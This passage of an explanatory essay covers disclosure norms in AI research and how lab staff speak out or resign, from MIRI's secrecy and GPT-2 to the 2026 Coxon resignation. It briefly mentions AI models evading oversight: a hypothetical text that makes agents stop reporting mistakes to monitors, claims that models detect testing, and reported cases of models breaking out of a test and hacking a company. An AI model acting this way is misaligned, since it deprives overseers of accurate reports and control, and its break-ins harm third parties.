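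Soares worried mainly that nobody could predict where a theoretical insight would lead. It might resemble interval arithmetic, a method of calculation that tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers any faster, in which case MIRI could safely publish it. But it might resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of systems that can. He favoured long delays before publication because an idea about controlling AI could likewise help someone build a more powerful AI, perhaps five or ten years later.

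He also thought openness was making his researchers timid. They tended to "flinch away" from ideas that might speed up AI, because checking each one for danger took so much effort. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would leave the room. The policy let them explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. A LessWrong commenter in the thread *On MIRI's new research directions* found it "quite sensible" because it would help people focus.

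Soares wrote that MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and admitted that outside researchers working on the same problems would lose out. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, cautiously welcomed the policy and thought it would at least generate data about its own consequences.

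MIRI predicted that its secrecy policy would speed up its research, but the policy hid most of the results outsiders would have needed to check that prediction. In late 2020, MIRI began to scale back its alignment research. MIRI (2024) described a new focus on telling policymakers and the public that catastrophe was extremely likely, although Soares had written in 2018 that outreach was not the aim. Secrecy may not have caused the change, since the alignment problem may have been too hard.

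### The GPT-2 experiment

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In February 2019 it tested this approach on GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, the training data and the code, because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

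Many machine-learning researchers disliked OpenAI's delay in releasing the model. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype, spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Other critics pointed out that a well-funded propagandist could build a similar model, while most academics could not afford to. Supporters thought researchers should practise caution on a model that was probably harmless, so that they would know how to handle a dangerous one.

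Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 and announced in June that he would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and people in AI safety. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he had come to believe that researchers needed shared habits of caution before a truly dangerous model appeared. His decision is better evidence of influence than borrowed vocabulary would be, because he gave up a chance of recognition after hearing an argument. However, his copy was weaker than the original, so he gave up less than he first thought. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released their own copy. The following year Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that later published much larger models.

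Withholding, once an experiment, is now standard practice at frontier labs. They generally provide their strongest models through their own servers, withhold the weights and most training details, and publish a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report cited both competition and safety as reasons for omitting the model's size and training methods. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. Secrecy fit both the rationalist norm and the company's commercial interest, so it doesn't by itself show which one the company was following.

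The same companies also sometimes publish weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives Google's Gemma family and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples from labs that mostly keep their models closed. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that the copy stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and watched for misuse, but with gpt-oss it tried to estimate the worst case before release.

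Outsiders still have to trust whoever decides what is too dangerous to share. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes four levels of disclosure and a formal procedure for judging claimed information hazards. None of the ten alignment papers in its pilot review cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of their main claims. Ten is a very small sample, but if researchers seldom check published work, they are even less likely to catch mistakes in work that stays private.

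### "If I painted something offensive"

Free-software programmers start from Freedom 0, the right of anyone to run a program for any purpose. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) says that giving up control over what others do with the code is "kind of the point". The developers Coleman and Kelty studied cared about the freedom to change software as well as to use it. This norm is much harder to defend for AI tools, because they may harm people who have never used them.

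Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, asked how the people behind one such tool thought about this. They do not name the project, which makes deepfakes (videos that put one person's face on another's body). They cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. They chose the project because its leaders had taken a public ethical stand, so its members had probably thought about harm more than most.

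David Widder interviewed eleven people, mostly by video call, for about an hour each. All were men, most lived in the United States or Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. They had a median of seven years' experience in programming, two in AI and two with the project. Some wrote or tested the code, others helped users or moderated discussions, and a few made deepfakes for a living.

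They often thought of the licence first. The project used the GPL, which lets anyone use the code and requires anyone who distributes an altered version to offer it on the same terms. "There is no takesies-backsies," one contributor said. This was broadly true, since changing the licence would have needed the consent of many anonymous contributors. But one of the leaders who complained of having no control had helped choose the licence, and he did not describe that as a decision he had made.

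Many also considered the technology inevitable because the original face-swapping code had already spread across the internet, and users would go to a competitor if this project closed. Other participants argued that tools are neutral. One compared the developers to a paint manufacturer, whom nobody would blame for an offensive painting, and several mentioned Photoshop. A few thought wide access would protect people by teaching them to distrust video.

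The argument from inevitability doesn't account for how much difference a convenient tool can make. The leaders wanted to open the technology to people without specialist training, which only makes sense if ease of use affects who uses it. One participant acknowledged that built-in restrictions would stop many people who want to make abusive pornography, because they just want the result and don't care how the software works. The leaders had discussed a filter for pornographic images and a watermark to identify fakes. They decided against such limits because a skilled user could remove them, and because they feared that users would move to a copy of the project run by people with no ethical rules.

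Instead they used their control over their own time and forums. They stated publicly that the software was for ethical uses. Moderators banned all discussion of sexual content from the chat server and message board, refused technical help to anyone who wanted to make it, and expelled people who asked. This discouraged some uses without violating Freedom 0, which gives users the right to run the program but doesn't oblige anyone to teach them how. The rules didn't stop people who kept quiet about what they were making. One leader sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that users were making pornography. He needed the reports to improve the software, so he tried not to look at the details.

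This restraint came only partly from conscience. Participants spoke about consent, and one said he asked himself, "would I show my mom?" But Google had also removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had hidden it behind a login page. The leaders wrote their public statement and cleaned up the project's pages partly in response. Pressure from companies the developers depended on affected their conduct but didn't change their view of software.

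Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm from how people build a system and harm from how others use it. Open code helps with the first kind because readers can spot mistakes and tricks. One participant recalled a closed deepfake program whose maker had hidden software in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, which readers could have found if the code had been open. But people can't tell from the code what videos someone will make with the program.

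The interviews cannot show whether Freedom 0 produced these attitudes or gave the developers a respectable way to express views they already had. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer who campaigns for ethical software, asks whether the developers' justifications are "comforting fictions". The sample is also limited because participants volunteered in response to a message posted by a project leader, so people who had left the project in disgust were unlikely to take part.

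### Open weights and unwanted refusals

Developers who release a model's weights lose control over how they are used, just as they do when they release code. Many people in open-model communities also object to refusals, which they regard as a company's decision about what they may do on their own computers. In 2023 the developer Eric Hartford, who published models without refusals, argued that a computer should obey its owner and that one company's moral standards shouldn't bind every culture. He thought people who built products on a model could add whatever limits suited their users, a view that Nous Research later shared. This approach makes sense for a novelist writing a frightening villain or a business with its own filters, but it does less to protect people from users who want to deceive them.

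Other supporters of openness want more safety work. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model, and calls for more open safety tools. With such tools, a hospital could test a model for its own purposes and add suitable checks, though a criminal running a private copy could leave those checks out.

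One argument for open weights is that outside researchers can examine the model itself, repeat a company's tests and be sure that nobody has changed the model since. Users who cannot send private records to another company can run it on their own machines, and programmers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Openness also spreads power, because no company or government can easily withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In 2026 US export controls temporarily shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, as the rationalist commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #179 Part 2*. People who depended on that model had to wait, but they could have kept working with downloaded weights.

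Mowshowitz sees it as a danger that open models cannot have an emergency off-switch. Commenting on a proposal to require one for powerful models, he objects to exempting open models on the grounds that they cannot comply. Yudkowsky has called open-sourcing powerful AI "just sheer catastrophe", according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*.

Rationalists do not all agree with him. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander is neutral and would not spend political effort on a ban now. He argues that the big companies don't know how to align AI either, so hobbyists are not making a controlled situation unsafe. If the companies did learn how, he expects their lead of about six months over open models to give them time to warn everyone. But Sebastian Raschka calculates that the lead had shrunk to about three months by December 2026, which would leave much less time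 to prepare.

Open models spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But an open licence does not settle a builder's legal duties. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns researchers that the European Union's exemption for open-source AI does not cover high-risk systems or general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

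### What researchers tell surveys

Recent surveys address publication only indirectly. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked people who had published AI papers what worried them most. Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, who were surveyed in the summer of 2024, 10.6% named malicious use and 9.9% named misuse, the two most common answers. Only 3% named existential risk, so most worries about misuse evidently do not depend on the beliefs about extinction that led MIRI to hold back its research. But a researcher can worry about misuse and still publish everything, and only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey.

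Attitudes to openness also depend on what would become public. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people who take part in peer review, in which experts assess papers submitted to a conference. Over 80% supported publishing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% supported releasing rejected manuscripts. Respondents worried that a public rejection would count against a paper when it was resubmitted elsewhere, a concern about careers rather than dangerous knowledge.

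In October 2024, a smaller survey, reported in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025), asked members of a specialist group on text-generating systems how others could misuse their work and how to prevent it. Respondents suggested ethical review, warning labels and limits inside the models. Another recommendation was to open-source as much as possible so that other people could criticise the work. One respondent thought it ridiculous to ask about the negative effects of such technology, since anyone could ask the same about matches or a hammer. The deepfake developers had made much the same argument. Only 23 people answered, from a mailing list of 400 to 500, so the replies illustrate the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

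The oldest and most relevant result comes from a survey in late 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages. A strong majority of the machine-learning researchers surveyed said institutions in their field should review work for possible harm before publishing it. Their support might have been weaker if the question had mentioned a committee rejecting their own paper. None of these results separates members of a movement from other researchers, so they cannot show where anyone learned to be open or cautious.

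### A flaw in five models

Suppose a researcher finds a short passage of text that makes AI agents stop reporting their mistakes to the software that monitors them. It works on two closed models and three open ones, and nobody understands why.

Under the security norm, the researcher would tell all five developers and set a publication date 90 days away. The companies with closed models could change them for every user at once. The developers of open models could publish corrected versions, but thousands of old copies would stay in use. The researcher would publish on the set date so that people running those copies could protect themselves.

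A rationalist researcher who takes information hazards seriously would probably tell the same developers but set no date for publication. In this view, the passage itself is dangerous, and even a vague announcement could prompt other people to look for one like it. The researcher might share the finding with a few trusted colleagues and publish only a method of defence. If no defence existed, the researcher would say nothing publicly, whereas the security norm would call for publication to warn users and embarrass the developers.

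An open-source developer might post the passage on the first day, along with a program for testing models against it. People running open copies have no company to protect them, and the developer would say they have as much right to the information as Google does. If a stranger then asked for help hiding an agent's mistakes from an employer, the developer could refuse and ban that person from the forum, but the passage would still be public.

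Much depends on how likely an attacker is to find the passage independently. If the chance is 1% a month, it adds up to about 11% over a year:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

Researchers have estimated that an ordinary software flaw has a roughly 6–20% chance of being rediscovered within a year. If the chance for an AI flaw is in that range, publishing the passage would give it to many attackers who would not otherwise have had it. If the chance is 10% a month, it reaches about 72% over a year, and withholding the passage for that year would mostly keep the information from people who could have used it to defend themselves. Flaws in an AI model may be easier to rediscover than those in ordinary software because anyone can type prompts into the model, but the researcher would have to guess how much easier.

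## Do movement ties affect who speaks out or resigns?

An employee who thinks the employer itself is the danger has less guidance than the researcher who found a flaw in five models, who had three established rules to choose from. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

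A tie to a movement could make it easier to speak out or resign. It can give an employee a reason to act, friends who will approve, and an introduction to a lawyer or a journalist. A foundation may offer a grant or a new job to someone who resigns. But a tie can also give an employee a reason to stay and keep quiet. Effective altruists argue for joining the labs partly so that careful people work there, and those who resign lose whatever influence they had. Since a tie could lead someone to stay or to leave, it explains little about their decision unless we know what similar people without the tie would have done.

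Testing whether movement ties affect who speaks out or resigns requires comparing the rates among people with and without ties. Suppose 150 of a lab's 200 safety researchers have ties to EA, and twelve of the 200 resign in protest, nine of them with ties. Three-quarters of the protesters have ties, but the resignation rate is 6% both among those with ties (9 of 150) and among those without (3 of 50). No lab has published figures like these. Individual cases can still show how a tie affected a particular person, though the public mostly hears about people who spoke out.

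### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to sort through more drone video than the department's analysts could watch. Google supplied software and engineering help. Most Google employees learned of the contract in early 2018, from discussions on internal forums and then from a report in Gizmodo. Some wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel it. Their letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About 4,000 employees signed, roughly one in twenty at Google's parent company, and about a dozen resigned.

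The documented ties are to AI ethics and labour organising. Meredith Whittaker, one of the organisers, led a research group at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, circulated a petition in support. A campaigner against autonomous weapons helped write another letter, which more than a thousand academics signed. These people brought arguments, publicity and organising experience.

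However, few of the 4,000 signatories can have belonged to any of these groups. Their letter appealed mostly to Google's motto, "Don't be evil", and to the trust of its users. The company had long encouraged staff to argue with management on internal forums, and its engineers could easily find other jobs. Signing also meant giving up much less than resigning did. The few organisers may have needed their outside ties, but for most signatories it was enough that the letter matched how Google had described itself to them.

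In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. The concession cost Google little in the short run. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, and the parent company's annual revenue was about $110 billion. But leaked emails showed that executives had hoped for much more work to follow. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors.

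Google removed the promise about weapons in February 2025. By then, protesting had become riskier for staff. In April 2024, the company had dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, and the directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors.

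By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Two of those four had documented ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which also funded her research centre at Georgetown University. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. D'Angelo was a director of Asana, the software company run by Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy's grants. Conspiracy theorists could easily count this as a third tie, but it was an ordinary business link.

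The OpenAI directors who fired Altman cited his conduct. Toner said in 2024 that he had repeatedly withheld information, that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he gave the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, much of it based on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Neither Sutskever nor Murati is known for ties to effective altruism. An essay in Pirate Wires defending the Beff Jezos account against Forbes nevertheless called effective altruism "the philosophical agent of OpenAI's recent near death experience", but offered no evidence for this in that passage.

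A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI paid for the review and published only a summary, but the findings match the former directors' account that honesty was the main issue. Toner and McCauley may have been more willing than other directors to put the mission ahead of the company's value, and EA may have encouraged that. But the non-profit's legal structure required every director to do so.

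The staff letter was also a way of speaking out, and money was plausibly one reason employees signed it. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, up from about $29 billion earlier that year. Ignoring dilution, a stake worth $1 million at the lower valuation would have sold for almost $3 million. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft offered to match employees' pay, which made signing less risky. Business Insider later reported that some staff had felt pressure from colleagues. Many also trusted Altman or wanted to save the company.

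More than nine in ten employees signed, so the signatories almost certainly included people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, publicly called for the board to resign. If a movement was directing its members at OpenAI that weekend, it had little influence on them.

### The departures of 2024

Six months later, Leike and Sutskever resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint came from his job, since he led the team that had not received the computing power it was promised. Within two weeks he joined Anthropic, another frontier lab.

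Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI's exit papers included a promise of silence that had no end date, and departing employees could not reveal that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Together, these figures suggest he was prepared for his family to be left with about $300,000.

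Kelsey Piper of Vox exposed the terms in May. Altman apologised and said he had not known about them, though Vox then found his signature on company documents giving OpenAI such powers over equity. The company released most former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a Vox section inspired by effective altruism. Shared acquaintances may therefore have helped former staff find a journalist who knew the subject, though almost any technology reporter would have wanted the story.

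Like OpenAI, Anthropic had asked for such promises. Many members of LessWrong, a rationalist forum, liked Anthropic best of the AI labs, but people there still pressed the company about them. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed on the forum that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had included such promises. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

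On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and protect employees who go public after other channels have failed. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, advised the group without charge.

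Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones withheld their names. At least three of the seven named signatories (Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler) had worked for research groups that effective altruist funders supported. Ties to the movement are therefore much better documented here than at Google. These ties could have helped the signatories speak out in several ways, since they had a developed argument about the danger, friends who agreed with it and a field outside the labs where they could work. However, most of them had also done safety or governance work, so they had seen decisions that other staff had not. The public row over the exit papers had also made it harder for OpenAI to punish them.

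Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how unreliable the label "effective altruist" can be. Some effective altruists count him as one of them because he helped run the FTX philanthropic fund, while others point out that he has hardly used the label since. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said that the document he shared was harmless, and that he was dismissed partly because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security. He went on to run an investment firm that bets on powerful AI.

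### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience than any of these people. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote of both companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was leaving the industry. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

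As Stanciuc explains, Coxon thought the labs' safety efforts could not withstand the pressure to compete. He did not accuse the safety researchers of faking their work. They saw the danger but carried on because they expected a less careful rival to overtake them if they stopped. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces another of his posts, which claimed that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible".

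In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what the race would make companies do later, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help them justify it. He also said models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was "correct". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) adds that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

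According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." His essay the day before had raised similar worries about AI systems improving themselves. But Coxon had suggested that governments might need to ban improvements in model capabilities temporarily, while Amodei wrote that slowing the pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei could therefore agree about the danger and still keep the company on roughly its existing course.

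Paddo counted 169 million views for Coxon's first post within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation received. Paddo attributes this to the senior colleagues who agreed with Coxon, and borrows Zvi Mowshowitz's term "preference cascade" for when people reveal a belief they had kept private because they see others doing so.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small difference between two groups can determine whether one person's action starts a cascade. In a group of a hundred employees with the same private worry, one might speak even if nobody else has, another once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for ninety-nine. When the first speaks, everyone eventually follows. But if the second employee also waits for two others, the first speaks and nobody follows. That employee would then seem to be a lone crank, even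 though the group's views are almost identical to those of the group in which everyone spoke.

A movement could matter a great deal here just by giving one or two people the nerve to speak early. But the size of Coxon's audience has other possible explanations. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, notes that OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which gave the public a concrete example. She also mentions growing concern about jobs and data centres. Coxon was not the first Anthropic employee to speak out in 2026, either. Fortune (2026) counts his departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the frontier labs since 2023, a count that includes July's letter on pacing.

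### Did a network help him?

Critics soon argued that Coxon's fears about AI predated his work on it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) calls him a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before entering the industry. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI and has long disagreed with the movement about how dangerous that would be.

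Goertzel says that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, which had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. He also says that in 2022 Coxon received a scholarship from a programme for people concerned with the long-term future, run by Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. His source for the scholarship is the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank that had read the foundation's filings. But Goertzel admits that records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public, and he calls the exact sum "online gossip".

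The scholarship is an allegation, since no first-hand record of the award has surfaced, and paddo observed on 13 September that nobody had answered the claims about funding. If it is accurate, the scholarship would be a real tie, because the programme was meant to support people with such concerns. The fellowship would be a much weaker tie, since a person can study somewhere without sharing its donors' views.

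Coxon's early interest in the subject is better documented. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile on ChinaTechNews.com, says that he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. It also repeats a former colleague's comment to The Wall Street Journal. The colleague, Will DePue, said Coxon was a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers did. These descriptions can both be true, because many normal AI researchers had read Bostrom by 2026.

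Goertzel thinks Coxon followed advice from 80,000 Hours to take a job at a lab and change it from within, but this fits poorly with Coxon's work on pretraining, which makes models more capable. 80,000 Hours generally warns people against such work. Coxon may have ignored that part of the advice, or never taken any of it. Goertzel has better evidence that Coxon wanted to campaign. He quotes Coxon telling TIME that he admired Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do work "in that vein". Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had thus provided a model for a career after resigning, though the quote doesn't show that anybody had offered Coxon a job.

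The publicity was at least partly planned. Paddo, citing sceptics who checked the times, reports that The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared his thread within 15 minutes. He must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand and may have told some allies in advance. People who resign to make a point often plan publicity this way, as do companies launching products.

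Parker Thayer, a researcher who has worked for the Capital Research Center, went further, describing the thread as the beginning of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*). He points out that some of the accounts that spread it share funders, and that two of those funders, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have also invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that the groundwork for a "psy op" had been laid long before.

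Shared funding shows that people in a network could have helped Coxon, but not that anyone asked them to. They may have shared his posts quickly because they already agreed with him. Thayer also found the timing suspicious because Senator Bernie Sanders was about to propose a ban on superintelligence. But paddo says Sanders was already drafting his bill, so Coxon's news could have been convenient for Sanders without anyone arranging it.

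Coxon's finances don't clearly show whether he stood to gain or lose money. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. Paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most, and critics have said six weeks. On any of these accounts he gave up the shares, since employees had to stay for six months. He still owns equity in OpenAI. Strict regulation could make that less valuable by slowing the company down, or more valuable by keeping new competitors out, as some of the critics Ough describes expect.

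### Is the warning true?

Whether Coxon had help has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. An engineer could be right or wrong about that with or without a past scholarship, a press strategy or friends in the movement. His ties matter more for how much weight to give his testimony, which also depends on the claim he is making.

His claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone is about his colleagues, who are well placed to check it. Hubinger, Marks and Benton broadly agreed with it, under their own names, while working for a company he had criticised. But they are only three people at the lab most associated with such fears, so their agreement does not show what most AI engineers think.

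Hubinger's predicted figure is a personal estimate, and colleagues who have read the same arguments may make the same mistake. His agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if he had reached the figure independently. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is more useful, because he runs the work and has no obvious reason to make it look worse than it is.

Forlini objects that Coxon offered no documents and no examples of managers ignoring a warning. That is a fair criticism of the charge that the companies are acting irresponsibly, but it has less force against the general warning, since no internal email could prove that a future system will escape control. She also complains that he named no legislation, although he had at least raised the possibility of a temporary ban.

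Security experts interviewed for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* gave a narrower reading of the recent break-ins. Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits said they had generally been "security incidents" and suggested that better security might be the more attainable place to start. But he declined to predict the future and thought alignment was a harder problem than security. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring, saying a large enough group of coordinated agents would eventually find a way in.

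In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mostly on faulty test arrangements. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it said that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to act on the opportunity those faults created. This supports Coxon's concern that models can behave badly in ways their makers do not foresee, but it falls far short of showing that they will kill everyone by 2030.

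### The people who stayed

Hubinger has stronger documented ties to the rationalist community than Coxon. He worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, before joining Anthropic, and he thinks the risk of extinction is high, but he stayed at the company. Neel Nanda, who has mentored many MATS fellows, signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and he also stayed. He said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, but wanted employees to have the right to warn.

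Other people with movement ties have joined the labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains why he joined the company after almost seven years at the foundation, where he had led a team that studied whether AI would arrive soon, advance quickly, have large effects and turn out badly. He went to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He showed his essay to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself. Sharing a draft this way helps a writer stay on good terms with both organisations, but it may also discourage the writer from including the most awkward points.

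Early in the movement's history, Amodei signed a pledge to give away at least a tenth of his income, and eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as widely considered a key figure of those years. He now denies any link to the movement. People with similar early ties have gone on to resign, to do safety work inside a lab, and to run one. A tie may make a person more likely to think about leaving, but it evidently doesn't determine whether they do.

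The worry has also spread well beyond the people known for speaking out. In November 2026, staff told Mills of Axios that their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. According to Mills, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

More than two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are not a random sample, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or half. Axios did not separate sources with movement ties from those without. If alarm at the labs is now as common as the sources say, ties probably affect who can risk acting on it more than who is worried. An employee with a mortgage, a work visa tied to the job and no friends outside the company may stay silent after seeing the same test results as Coxon.

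### What the law protects

American law has long protected people who report certain crimes and frauds, but it does little for employees who fear something dangerous and legal. In July 2024, people acting for OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements could stop staff from reporting violations to the agency. Federal rules already forbade such restrictions. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report either serious dangers or violations of the law.

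California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The act forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

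These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon trained models, so he would probably not have qualified, and a post on X is not a report to any of the bodies the act lists. The act would not have given him his unvested shares either, because he resigned from Anthropic rather than being dismissed.

European rules give more protection to people who go public. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. It can protect someone who speaks to the press if official channels have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. But the person still has to be reporting a breach, so the directive doesn't protect someone who reports only that a company is racing a competitor.

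The engineer with the doubtful safety test has the kind of job that California's act was written for, and could report the result anonymously. But a bad first run followed by two good ones may not count as a specific and substantial danger, and a small team would probably guess who had complained.

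## What effect do AI ethics critics and pause campaigners have on builders?

Nearly all pause campaigners and most AI ethics critics don't work for the AI companies they press to change, so they have no shares to give up and no internal channel to report to. Some of the best-known critics, though, once worked for the companies. The critics mostly offer builders methods and objections, while the campaigners want the work to stop and sometimes ask employees to quit.

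### Methods that engineers adopted

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying gender from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test some months later, after the first results had made the news. All three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

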